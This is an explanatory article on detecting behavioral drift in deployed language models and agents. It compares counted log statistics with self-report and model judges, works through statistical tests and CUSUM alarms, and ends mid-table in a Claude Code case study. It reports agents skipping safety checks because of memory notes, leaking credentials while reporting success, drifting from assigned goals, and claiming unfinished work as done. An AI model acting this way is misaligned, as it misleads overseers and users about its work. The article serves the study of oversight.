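# Counting behavior versus asking the model: two ways to detect drift in AI systems

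## Drift and the ways of watching for it

A large language model is a program that generates text using billions of numerical parameters, or weights, which its developer sets during training. Companies release these models as chatbots, as services that other software reaches through an API (application programming interface), and as agents, which use files and commands to carry out tasks such as repairing code. Before release, developers test how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or flatters its users. The results describe the system at the time of the test, and it may behave differently months later, either because someone intended the change or as a side effect that nobody checked for.

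Drift here means a lasting change in how a deployed AI system behaves, compared with a stated earlier period or version called the baseline. Ordinary variation in a system's answers to the same question from one run to the next doesn't count, because it isn't a lasting change. Without a stated baseline, nobody can check a complaint that a model "has got worse". A change in any direction counts, so a model that becomes more careful has drifted too. The definition covers the whole system, not only the weights, because several causes of drift leave the weights unchanged.

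One way to detect drift is to count what the system did, using its logs. Another is to rely on a model's judgment, either by asking the system about itself or by having a model read the logs. Practice is unsettled, and NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reported repeated calls for guidance on methods, drawing on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI systems after release.

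### Where drift comes from

The most direct cause of drift is a change to the model's weights. Developers often change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, explained that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which costs too much to repeat, whereas fine-tuning is cheap, is done regularly, and heavily affects behavior. A model may therefore keep an ability but stop displaying it. Fine-tuning can also affect behavior well beyond its target. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions (researchers call this emergent misalignment), and others in which entirely benign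 training data weakened a model's safety training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds two other causes: quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computing, and distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

A customer who reaches a model through an API may never learn that it has changed. Providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes. Many also offer version-pinned addresses, which signal that the model will stay the same. But according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a provider may still change the software or hardware behind a pinned version, or modify the model in response to new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training), and third parties do little to monitor for such changes. *Referential Security as a New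 Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes drift from substitution, in which a provider swaps one model for another. Methods for detecting substitution pool many observations to average out variation within a single model, but that variation is what someone watching for drift needs to see. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents may refer to a model the provider no longer serves.

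A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, consists of its prompts, tools, memory and settings, and turns it into a product or an agent. To read a file or run a command, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, which the harness carries out. The harness can save the whole exchange in a session log. Many models also write reasoning tokens, intermediate text in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. Operators can often adjust how much of this reasoning a model does.

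Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, documents three harness changes that altered the company's coding agent. In early March, engineers lowered its default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month they introduced a bug. Once a session had sat idle for over an hour, the bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. In April they added an instruction that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested the bare model in those weeks would have found nothing wrong. Users of the product did notice, and one of them, Stella Laurenzo, went through 6,852 session files to find out what had changed (InfoQ, 2026).

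Behavior can also shift within one session while weights and settings stay fixed, because a model bases each reply on the preceding text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such drift in 57 real coding sessions. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question never affected the session itself. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model then scored, from 0 to 3, how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after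 the filler. The gap often appeared at the earliest point measured, and compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier conversation to save space, did not reliably close it.

This is drift in a weaker sense because it lasts only as long as the session, though a session may run to thousands of steps. It also doesn't necessarily lead to worse work. When models continued the same task, the real history made their tool calls more accurate. Ding and colleagues attributed this to the task information in the history.

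Memory files carry such effects from one session into the next, because many agents keep notes on a user's preferences and load them at the start of later work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users ask for speed during small coding tasks and then read the models' notes. Only 32 of the 575 notes tied the request to the task at hand, and most recorded speed as a standing goal. With such notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without running an available safety check in 72% of simulated high-stakes coding episodes, compared with fewer than 1% without notes, although nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to be careless. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports worse tool use in every model tested, even when only a small share of the stored memories was biased.

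One might look for drift in an agent's files instead of its behavior. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) trained a simple statistical scorer to tell whether an edit to an agent's skill file (instructions for a kind of task) made the agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. The scorer identified the direction correctly for 91.2% of 68 edits, though these were synthetic and designed to be clear-cut. But Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how far a note overreached did not consistently predict how often the agent then acted unsafely, so somebody still has to check what the agent does.

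### Four measures and one coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs. Its instructions tell it to run the test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code still works, before it reports a job as done. In March it did so in 460 of 500 sessions, or 92%. By June it does so in 310 of 500, or 62%, and nobody has noticed. (The agent and all its numbers are invented.)

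A counted statistic is a rate, ratio or frequency that a fixed rule computes from logged events, with no model judgment. Here the rule might compute the share of code-editing sessions in which a test command ran after the last edit. The shares for the two months are 92% and 62%, and anyone who applies the rule to the same logs gets the same figures. But the rule is crude. It counts a session with one trivial test the same as a session with the full suite, and if an engineer renames the test command, the figure drops sharply even though the agent behaves as before.

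Self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own behavior, tendencies or internal state. An engineer asks the June agent whether it runs the tests before finishing, and it answers that it always does. It gave the same answer in March. The instruction to run the tests is still in its prompt, and the agent may just be repeating it. In its engineering guidance on evaluations, Anthropic draws a related distinction between an agent's statement that it has booked a flight and the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

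In self-grading, a model rates its own transcripts. For example, the March agent gave its March sessions an average of 8 out of 10 for thoroughness, and the June agent gives its June sessions the same score. Whenever the model changes, so does the grader. If the update that weakened the agent's habit of testing also lowered its standard for thoroughness, the grade will stay the same while the behavior gets worse. A model that has become a stricter grader can also give lower scores to work of the same quality.

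A fixed judge is a separate model, with its version and prompt frozen, that labels or scores another model's transcripts. The company uses it to label all 1,000 sessions, in random order and with the dates removed, by whether the agent verified its change before reporting success. It labels 90% of the March sessions and 66% of the June sessions as verified. The March figure is slightly below the count because the judge does not accept a trivial test as verification. The judge does accept other kinds of checks, and perhaps sometimes a mere claim to have checked. This has a larger effect in June, when many more sessions lack a test run, and raises that month's figure slightly above the count.

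In many disputes about "asking the model", people treat these last three measures as one. A fixed outside judge relies on a model's judgment and makes mistakes, but it is not assessing itself. The claim that models cannot know their own habits is therefore an objection to self-report, and partly to self-grading, but not to a fixed outside judge. Nor does a judge's close agreement with human graders show that the agent can describe itself.

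Drift is harder to detect if the grader changes along with the system it grades, but a grader can stay fixed even when the two share a maker or weights. In their tests of how notes bias feedback, Liang and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as a fixed judge of several models, including Sonnet 4.6 itself. The notes changed the agent's behavior but not the judge's, because the judge ran in a separate call. Such a judge may well share the agent's biases and miss the same faults, but it will miss them in both of the periods being compared.

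### The difficulty with asking

Kaplan, whose method relies on an outside AI judge, rejects self-report as a way to detect drift because the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself, so the drift could distort that description too.

The argument shows that a reassuring answer from the model is not independent evidence, because the same change could have produced both the fault and the reassurance. But a drifted model could still describe itself correctly. Fine-tuning could change a habit and leave the model able to report the new one, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens. The answer depends largely on whether models can introspect, meaning that they can report an internal state accurately because the state itself causes the report.

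Kaplan's argument, as stated, also does not fit every kind of drift. When a memory note or a long session causes the drift, the model's parameters have not changed. But asking the model still raises a similar problem. If the engineer questions the test-skipping agent with its notes loaded, the notes shape the answer. If the engineer opens a fresh chat without them, the answer comes from a system that never had the fault.

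### Two comparisons across time

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. Later models have long since replaced both. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. The share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered dropped from 52% to 10%.

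Most of these are counted statistics, although the researchers labelled answers to sensitive questions by hand. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, so the researchers ran each version twice to see how often its answers differed between runs, a precaution that many later studies omitted. The rates were 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was real change. Kaplan regards this check as the closest published counterpart of a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is noise.

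The meaning of the counts was disputed. In the first version of the study by Chen and colleagues, every number in the prime test was prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal. Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always "composite". They interpreted this as a change in GPT-4's default guess, not a loss of ability. The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June model did call almost 99% of these numbers composite, but the March model got most of both kinds right, which is evidence against the idea that it was only guessing. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled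 from all composites in their range, including even numbers, which are easy to recognize as composite.

The programming result has a simpler explanation. By June, GPT-4 had begun wrapping its programs in formatting marks, which stopped them from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. The count detected a real change that would break any software expecting bare code, but it was a poor measure of whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

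More recently, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed judge to study how chatbots respond to users who slide into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, and a dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back. In early October 2025, the researchers ran 14 conversations through the API name gpt-5-chat-latest. They compared the results with those that an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, had obtained in mid-August using the same name and opening prompts. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, but in October helpful behavior exceeded harmful behavior by a factor of the same order.

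Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and two different teams ran the tests. The size of the October gap also depends on the grader. Two research assistants who scored the conversations by hand found helpful behavior ahead by about 5 to 2. But the researchers made the same August-to-October comparison for GPT-4o, and its scores stayed roughly the same, so it is hard to attribute the reversal to the judge or the test setup. OpenAI's documentation describes the model name as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind the name can change. Nobody outside the company can tell whether new weights, new instructions or a new safety filter changed the behavior.

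## How counts of behavior become a drift alarm

An agent's log records each message, tool call and result as an event, in time order. To turn the log into a drift alarm, someone has to choose an event to count, write a rule that finds it, pick a denominator, fix a baseline, test for a change, and set the threshold that triggers the alarm. Each step requires human judgment but not a model's.

### From log entries to a rate

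The bug-fixing agent's testing rates, 92% in March and 62% in June, measure how often it ran a test command after its last edit. A program can find that event in the logs, but "the agent checks its work" would be too vague to count. The engineers also need a matching rule, the exact pattern that marks a log entry as a test command. A rule that looks for "pytest", a common Python testing tool, also matches commands that only install pytest, and it misses tests the agent starts through a shortcut such as "make check". The engineers can estimate both kinds of error by reading samples of the entries the rule matched and the entries it didn't. They should settle the rule before they look at the suspect period, or they could keep adjusting it until the drop they expect appears.

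A raw total rises whenever customers use the agent more, so the engineers divide it by another count, and which one they choose can determine whether they see drift. Suppose the agent deletes one file per session in both months, but its average session grows from 40 tool calls to 80. Deletions per session stay flat, while deletions per 1,000 tool calls fall from 25 to 12.5. The best denominator is usually the number of opportunities for the event. For example, an agent that hasn't edited anything has nothing to test, so sessions without edits don't belong in the testing rate. A ratio of two behaviors, such as files read per edit, moves when either one changes, so it helps to record both counts too.

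The baseline can stay fixed, for instance at the month after release, or it can roll forward, so that engineers compare each week with the few weeks before it. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried both on simulated groups of agents that questioned one another and updated their memories. With a fixed baseline, the monitor raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, although nothing had gone wrong. Most of those alarms stopped when the baseline was the latest 200 steps. But the rolling baseline also adjusted to a harmful change, in which one agent gave a planted answer more and more often over 800 steps, so the monitor missed it. The monitor did raise an alarm when the same change took 10 steps. An operator can run both comparisons but will then have more alarms to investigate.

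Neither choice helps if the baseline period already contains the fault. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in long dialogues the decline began at the first turn, so no earlier period could serve as a baseline. A rate can also shift because customers bring a different mix of work, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Counting words, actions and outcomes

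Words are the easiest behavior to count. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI's staff counted verbal tics in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Later counts helped the company find the cause. Replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and the company traced the habit to a training reward that favored creature metaphors.

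The goblin count existed only because a researcher had noticed the word and asked for a count. A word list can also match too much, as Kaplan's did. When OpenAI extended its search to other creatures, it found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" were verbal tics as well, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Actions are easier to match than words because a tool call has a fixed name and labelled fields. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. The details that agents filled in, such as search terms and date formats, also varied a good deal between runs, but this variation had no clear link to whether the task succeeded. Success was linked to how stable the sequence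 of tools was. Agents got 90.2% of tasks right where the sequence was most stable, compared with 61.2% where it was least stable.

Outcomes, such as whether the repaired code passes its tests, are closest to what a customer cares about. But they also depend on how hard the tasks are and whether the tools worked that day, so the success rate may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. If outcomes are taken from the agent's own reports, the count only measures what the agent said. In a case study in *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a misleading memory led an airline-booking agent to send a customer's credentials to an attacker while it reported a successful booking. Counting success messages would have missed the leak, which the address in the payment call would have revealed.

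Pan and colleagues use exact text matching to compare actions by tool, arguments and order of execution. But a language model first extracts each action from the agent's output and puts it into a standard form, so the result depends on a model's interpretation of the transcript. This step is unnecessary if the harness already saves tool calls as structured records.

### Comparing two periods

For a share, such as the share of sessions with a test run, the standard tool is the two-proportion test:

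z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two periods, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sessions, and p is the share for both periods combined. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce if the agent had not changed. For the bug-fixing agent, p is 0.77 and the standard error is about 0.027, so a difference of 0.30 gives a z of about 11.3. The customary threshold is a z of 1.96 in either direction, which an unchanged agent exceeds in only 5% of comparisons. With far less data, the test may not detect a change. If the engineers had 50 sessions from each month, with test runs in 46 and 43 of them, z would be 0.96, which is below the threshold.

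A chi-squared test does the same job for several categories at once, such as the tools an agent calls. Suppose the engineers take 1,000 tool calls from each month:

| Tool | March | June | Expected in each month if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 480 | 400 | 440 |
| Search | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Edit a file | 200 | 260 | 230 |
| Run a command | 150 | 170 | 160 |

The statistic is

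χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is an observed count, E is the matching expected count, and Σ means adding up the result over all eight observed counts. The total here is 16.3. For four tools and two periods, the 5% threshold is 7.8, so the mix has changed by more than chance would explain. The test doesn't identify the tools responsible, but the separate terms do: reading and editing contribute 15.1 of the 16.3.

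Chi-squared grows with the amount of data, so it measures how surprising a change is, not how large. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the size:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

In this formula, pᵢ is tool i's share of the calls in March, qᵢ is its share in June, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common. For the table above, it is only 0.006. If the engineers had 100 calls from each month with the same shares, the divergence would still be 0.006, but chi-squared would drop to 1.6, far too low to trigger an alarm. The 1,000-call comparison therefore detects a real change that may be too small to matter.

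Published divergences are hard to compare because researchers use different scales. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, as above. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) mostly uses natural logarithms and in some tables reports the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.064 for the same table of tool calls.

Divergence also has no natural alarm threshold. It can't fall below zero, so two samples from an unchanged agent nearly always give a positive number, and it takes a null test to find out how large that number usually is. *AgentMark* (2026) measured divergence between repeated runs of the same model, using behavior distributions elicited from the model instead of logged counts. The average was 0.18 on a set of tool-use tasks and 0.46 on a set of simulated household tasks. A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 might work on tasks like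 the first set, but on tasks like the second it would go off constantly even with no drift.

Both statistics ignore order. An agent that reads, edits and then tests has the same mix of actions as one that tests, reads and then edits, but the second agent never checks its change. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

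distance = d(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

Here d(A, B) is the number of changes, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two sequences. Moving the test from the end to the beginning takes one deletion and one insertion, so the distance is 2/3, even though the divergence is zero.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that, even when nothing had changed, agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order more. In Yagubyan's experiment, two runs of the same agent on the same task had an average similarity of 0.87, which is a distance of 0.13. The similarity ranged from 0.71 for the least steady model to 0.92 for the steadiest, so each agent needs its own null test.

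*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) turns distances into a formal test by comparing whole sets of runs. The test adds the average similarity between runs within the first set to the average within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between runs from different sets. If both sets come from the same behavior, the result should be close to zero. When an agent's behavior varies a lot, all three averages fall together, so ordinary inconsistency doesn't look like drift.

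### Watching for drift week after week

These tests compare two periods once, but a monitor runs continuously. If engineers repeat a test at the 5% significance level every week for a year on an agent that never changes, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes a monitor by its alarm time, the first moment at which a running statistic passes a threshold. The monitor's designer tries to keep false alarms rare while the agent's behavior matches the baseline, and to detect real changes quickly.

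Suppose the agent writes "this should work now" an average of three times per 1,000 tool calls, and engineers have noticed that it does so when it hasn't checked. They count the phrase in each block of 1,000 calls. If the uses are independent of one another, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The simplest control chart sets an upper limit at three standard deviations above the mean, here about 8.2. If the true rate rises to 4.5, each block has only a 4% chance of exceeding the limit, so the alarm takes about 25 blocks on average to go off.

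The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) is quicker to detect small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from successive blocks:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Sₜ is the running total after block t, xₜ is the count in that block, and k is a reference value that the chart subtracts each time. The course slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explain that without this subtraction, a cumulative sum of deviations from the baseline wanders further from zero even when nothing has changed. The total also resets to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long run of low counts can't hide a later rise.

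The reference value lies between the baseline rate μ₀ and the raised rate μ₁ that the engineers want to catch. For Poisson counts, the documentation by Knoth, in *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1*, part of a free statistics package, gives it as

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With rates of 3 and 4.5, k is 1.5/0.405, or about 3.7. At the old rate, the total loses 0.7 per block on average and keeps returning to zero. At the new rate, it gains 0.8 per block, so it should reach a threshold of 5 after roughly six blocks. One possible run after the change looks like this:

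| Block | Uses of the phrase | Count minus 3.7 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6 | +2.3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | +1.3 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 5 | +1.3 | 5.8 (alarm) |

No single count here is remarkable. An agent still at the old rate would produce a six fairly often.

The threshold determines the average run length, which is the expected number of blocks between false alarms. In this example, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 50 blocks. That is acceptable if an alarm takes up ten minutes of somebody's time, but not if it halts a product. Raising the threshold to 10 puts several hundred blocks between false alarms but roughly doubles the delay to 12 blocks, which is still half the delay of the simple chart. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* suggests graded alerts, with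 average run lengths of 20 for heightened attention, 50 for an investigation and 100 for an immediate response.

A threshold that works for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* took CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. Engineers can avoid some of these errors by running logs from an unchanged version of their own agent through the chart before setting the threshold.

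### What rare events cost

The events that worry people most are often rare, and rare events need large samples. Suppose a chatbot refuses a harmless request in 0.4% of its replies, and engineers want to know whether a new version does so in 0.9%. The approximate number of replies they need from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The engineers therefore need about 4,000 independent replies per version, and would expect around 16 refusals from the old version and 36 from the new one. With 500 replies per version, they would expect two refusals from the old version and four or five from the new one, and could conclude very little even though the rate had more than doubled.

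By comparison, detecting the bug-fixing agent's fall from 92% to 62% takes only about 27 sessions per month. The same formula also gives the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest true change that a measure would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. With 500 sessions a month and a baseline of 92%, the minimum detectable drift is a fall of about 5.5 percentage points. A report of "no drift" means little without this figure, because a monitor with too little data will report no drift even when drift has occurred.

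A CUSUM chart has the same limits. In an example from Knoth's documentation, the baseline is 0.52 events per block, and the designer wants 500 blocks between false alarms and an average delay of seven blocks. The smallest change that meets both requirements is a tripling of the rate, to 1.56. For rarer events, charting the gaps between events can be more practical than charting the counts in fixed blocks. *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) provides design tables for such charts, which also work for proportions with a baseline of up to about 0.5%.

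### Events that come in clusters

The sample size of 4,000 is valid only if replies are independent, and logged replies rarely are. A model bases each step on the text before it, so an agent that has written "this should work now" once in a session is more likely to write it again. A broken tool can cause twenty retries in a row. Replies within a session also share a user, codebase and task, which vary between sessions.

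The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of events per session, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two events from the same session are than two from different sessions. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 tool calls from 20 sessions of 50 calls each, with a modest correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 calls carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Without a correction for this, a test will signal drift when only a few sessions are unusual. The Poisson chart also gives false alarms, because clustered events make block counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

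Correlations can be much larger than 0.1. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a LessWrong analysis of a public ranking of coding agents, found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between repeated attempts at the same task. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent made the confidence intervals half as wide as they should have been.

The simplest remedy is to count sessions instead of events, as the testing rate does by recording one yes or no per session. Sessions from one heavy user may still resemble each other, in which case the user is the better unit. Another option is to run both versions on the same fixed tasks and compare them task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test for this, which ignores the tasks on which both versions did the same:

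χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If only the old version ran the tests on 18 tasks (b), and only the new version ran them on 5 (c), the statistic is 7.3. This is above the 5% threshold of 3.8, so it is evidence of drift. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

### Many metrics at once

Once a log is in place, adding another metric takes little work, so dashboards soon contain many of them. If a company tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and the agent has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

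The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 metrics is tested at the 0.25% level. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but comparing 0.4% with 0.9% would then take about 7,700 replies per version instead of 4,000. The correction is also stricter than necessary when metrics overlap, as real ones do. For example, an agent that reads fewer files usually searches less too. A company can reduce the data it needs by naming two or three main metrics in advance and using the rest only to investigate alarms.

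The correction has to cover every test somebody ran, not only those in the final report. An engineer who tries four matching rules, three denominators and two baselines has 24 versions of one metric to choose from.

### A composite index and a score for goals

Combining many measures into one number is another way to avoid testing each one. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of cooperating agents, which combines 12 measures. Three cover response consistency, three tool use, three coordination between agents, and three what Rath calls behavioral boundaries, such as how often a human has to step in. The tool measures include a chi-squared statistic on tool frequencies and an edit distance on tool sequences. Rath scales each measure from 0 to 1 (perfectly stable), averages the measures within each group, and weights the four groups at 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and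 0.20. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

All the results come from simulation, not deployed agents. Rath modeled 847 workflows and reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in the drifting ones. The paper's list of limitations could mislead a hurried reader, because it refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months. The simulation can show how the index would respond to the kind of drift Rath built into it, but it provides no evidence about how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

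An agent could also change its use of tools completely without setting off the alarm. If all three tool measures fell from 1 to 0 while every other measure stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm requires a value below that. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from so few interactions. If an agent does something in 92% of interactions, an estimate from 20 of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

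Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured a narrower kind of drift in real models. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The models then faced pressure to act against that goal, for example in emails from stakeholders who wanted higher profits. The researchers chose stock trading partly because an agent's purchases and sales show which goal it is following, without relying on the agent's own account.

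Every stock served either the assigned goal or the competing one, which allowed a simple score:

goal drift through actions = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

Here φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal while under pressure, and φ_b is the same share in a baseline run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of the budget into matching stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Another score measures inaction after the agent has pursued the competing goal as a temporary step and should sell the stocks it bought for that goal. This score is the share of its final portfolio still in those stocks, minus the same share in the baseline run, again with a minimum of zero.

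Under pressure, models whose prompt merely stated the goal of maximizing profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A prompt that told them to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly. Inaction was usually the larger problem. When nobody applied pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases stayed almost entirely on target after the temporary phase, but it increasingly failed to sell the old stocks as that phase grew longer. A monitor that counted only purchases would have missed most of this drift.

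Setting the minimum score at zero biases the average slightly upward. Arike and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds, computed a score for each pair of runs, and then averaged the scores. Chance differences in the good direction are recorded as zero, so they can't offset those in the bad direction, and even an unchanged agent would score slightly above zero on average. If the difference between paired runs typically varied by 0.1, that average would be about 0.04. This is negligible next to a score of 0.9, but it matters when looking for small changes.

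The researchers also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of a run, and a judge model classified the answers. Across models, agents with higher drift scores generally named the wrong goal, or a mixture of the right and wrong goals, more often. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs, even though it scored 0.72 for inaction in the hardest setting, where it kept stocks it should have sold.

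*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently across the tests. In the hardest handover, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

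Menon and colleagues also changed the score. They calculate it from the portfolio at each step instead of a running total, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. They measure distance from the assigned goal without a baseline run, so a high score can reflect a misunderstanding the agent had from the start. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't say whether the budget included stocks the fund already held, and stopped once the prompt specified this.

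## A worked case: counting Claude Code's behavior in early 2026

In early 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. One complaint included statistics from two months of session logs. Anthropic later published an account of what had gone wrong, so the statistics can be compared with it date by date.

### Who filed the complaint, and whose logs it used

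Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page on April 2, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. GitHub is a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The issue came from an account called StellarAccident, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo had linked to that account on LinkedIn three weeks earlier. She wrote that since February Claude Code had been ignoring instructions, suggesting incorrect fixes and claiming to have finished work that it hadn't.

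The statistics came from a long report written by Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the analysis to Laurenzo alone. Laurenzo filed the issue, but the logs were almost certainly Ben Vanik's. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted the full report in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and wrote that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". A closing note in the report names "Ben" as the person who built the tools for the analysis. In the Hacker News discussion where bcherny (Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team) answered the complaint on April 6, a user called noxa claimed to be the report's author and linked to a script on the benvanik account.

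### What Claude counted

The logs ran from January 30 to April 1 and contained 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files. They came from four projects. Three were parts of a compiler called IREE, and the fourth was a system for running many agents together. Vanik remembered January as the month when the agent worked as expected, but Claude had deleted most of that month's logs. The report therefore uses January 30 to February 12 as its baseline and calls it the good period. It places the main break at March 8, the date of the first complaint about quality.

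| Count | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
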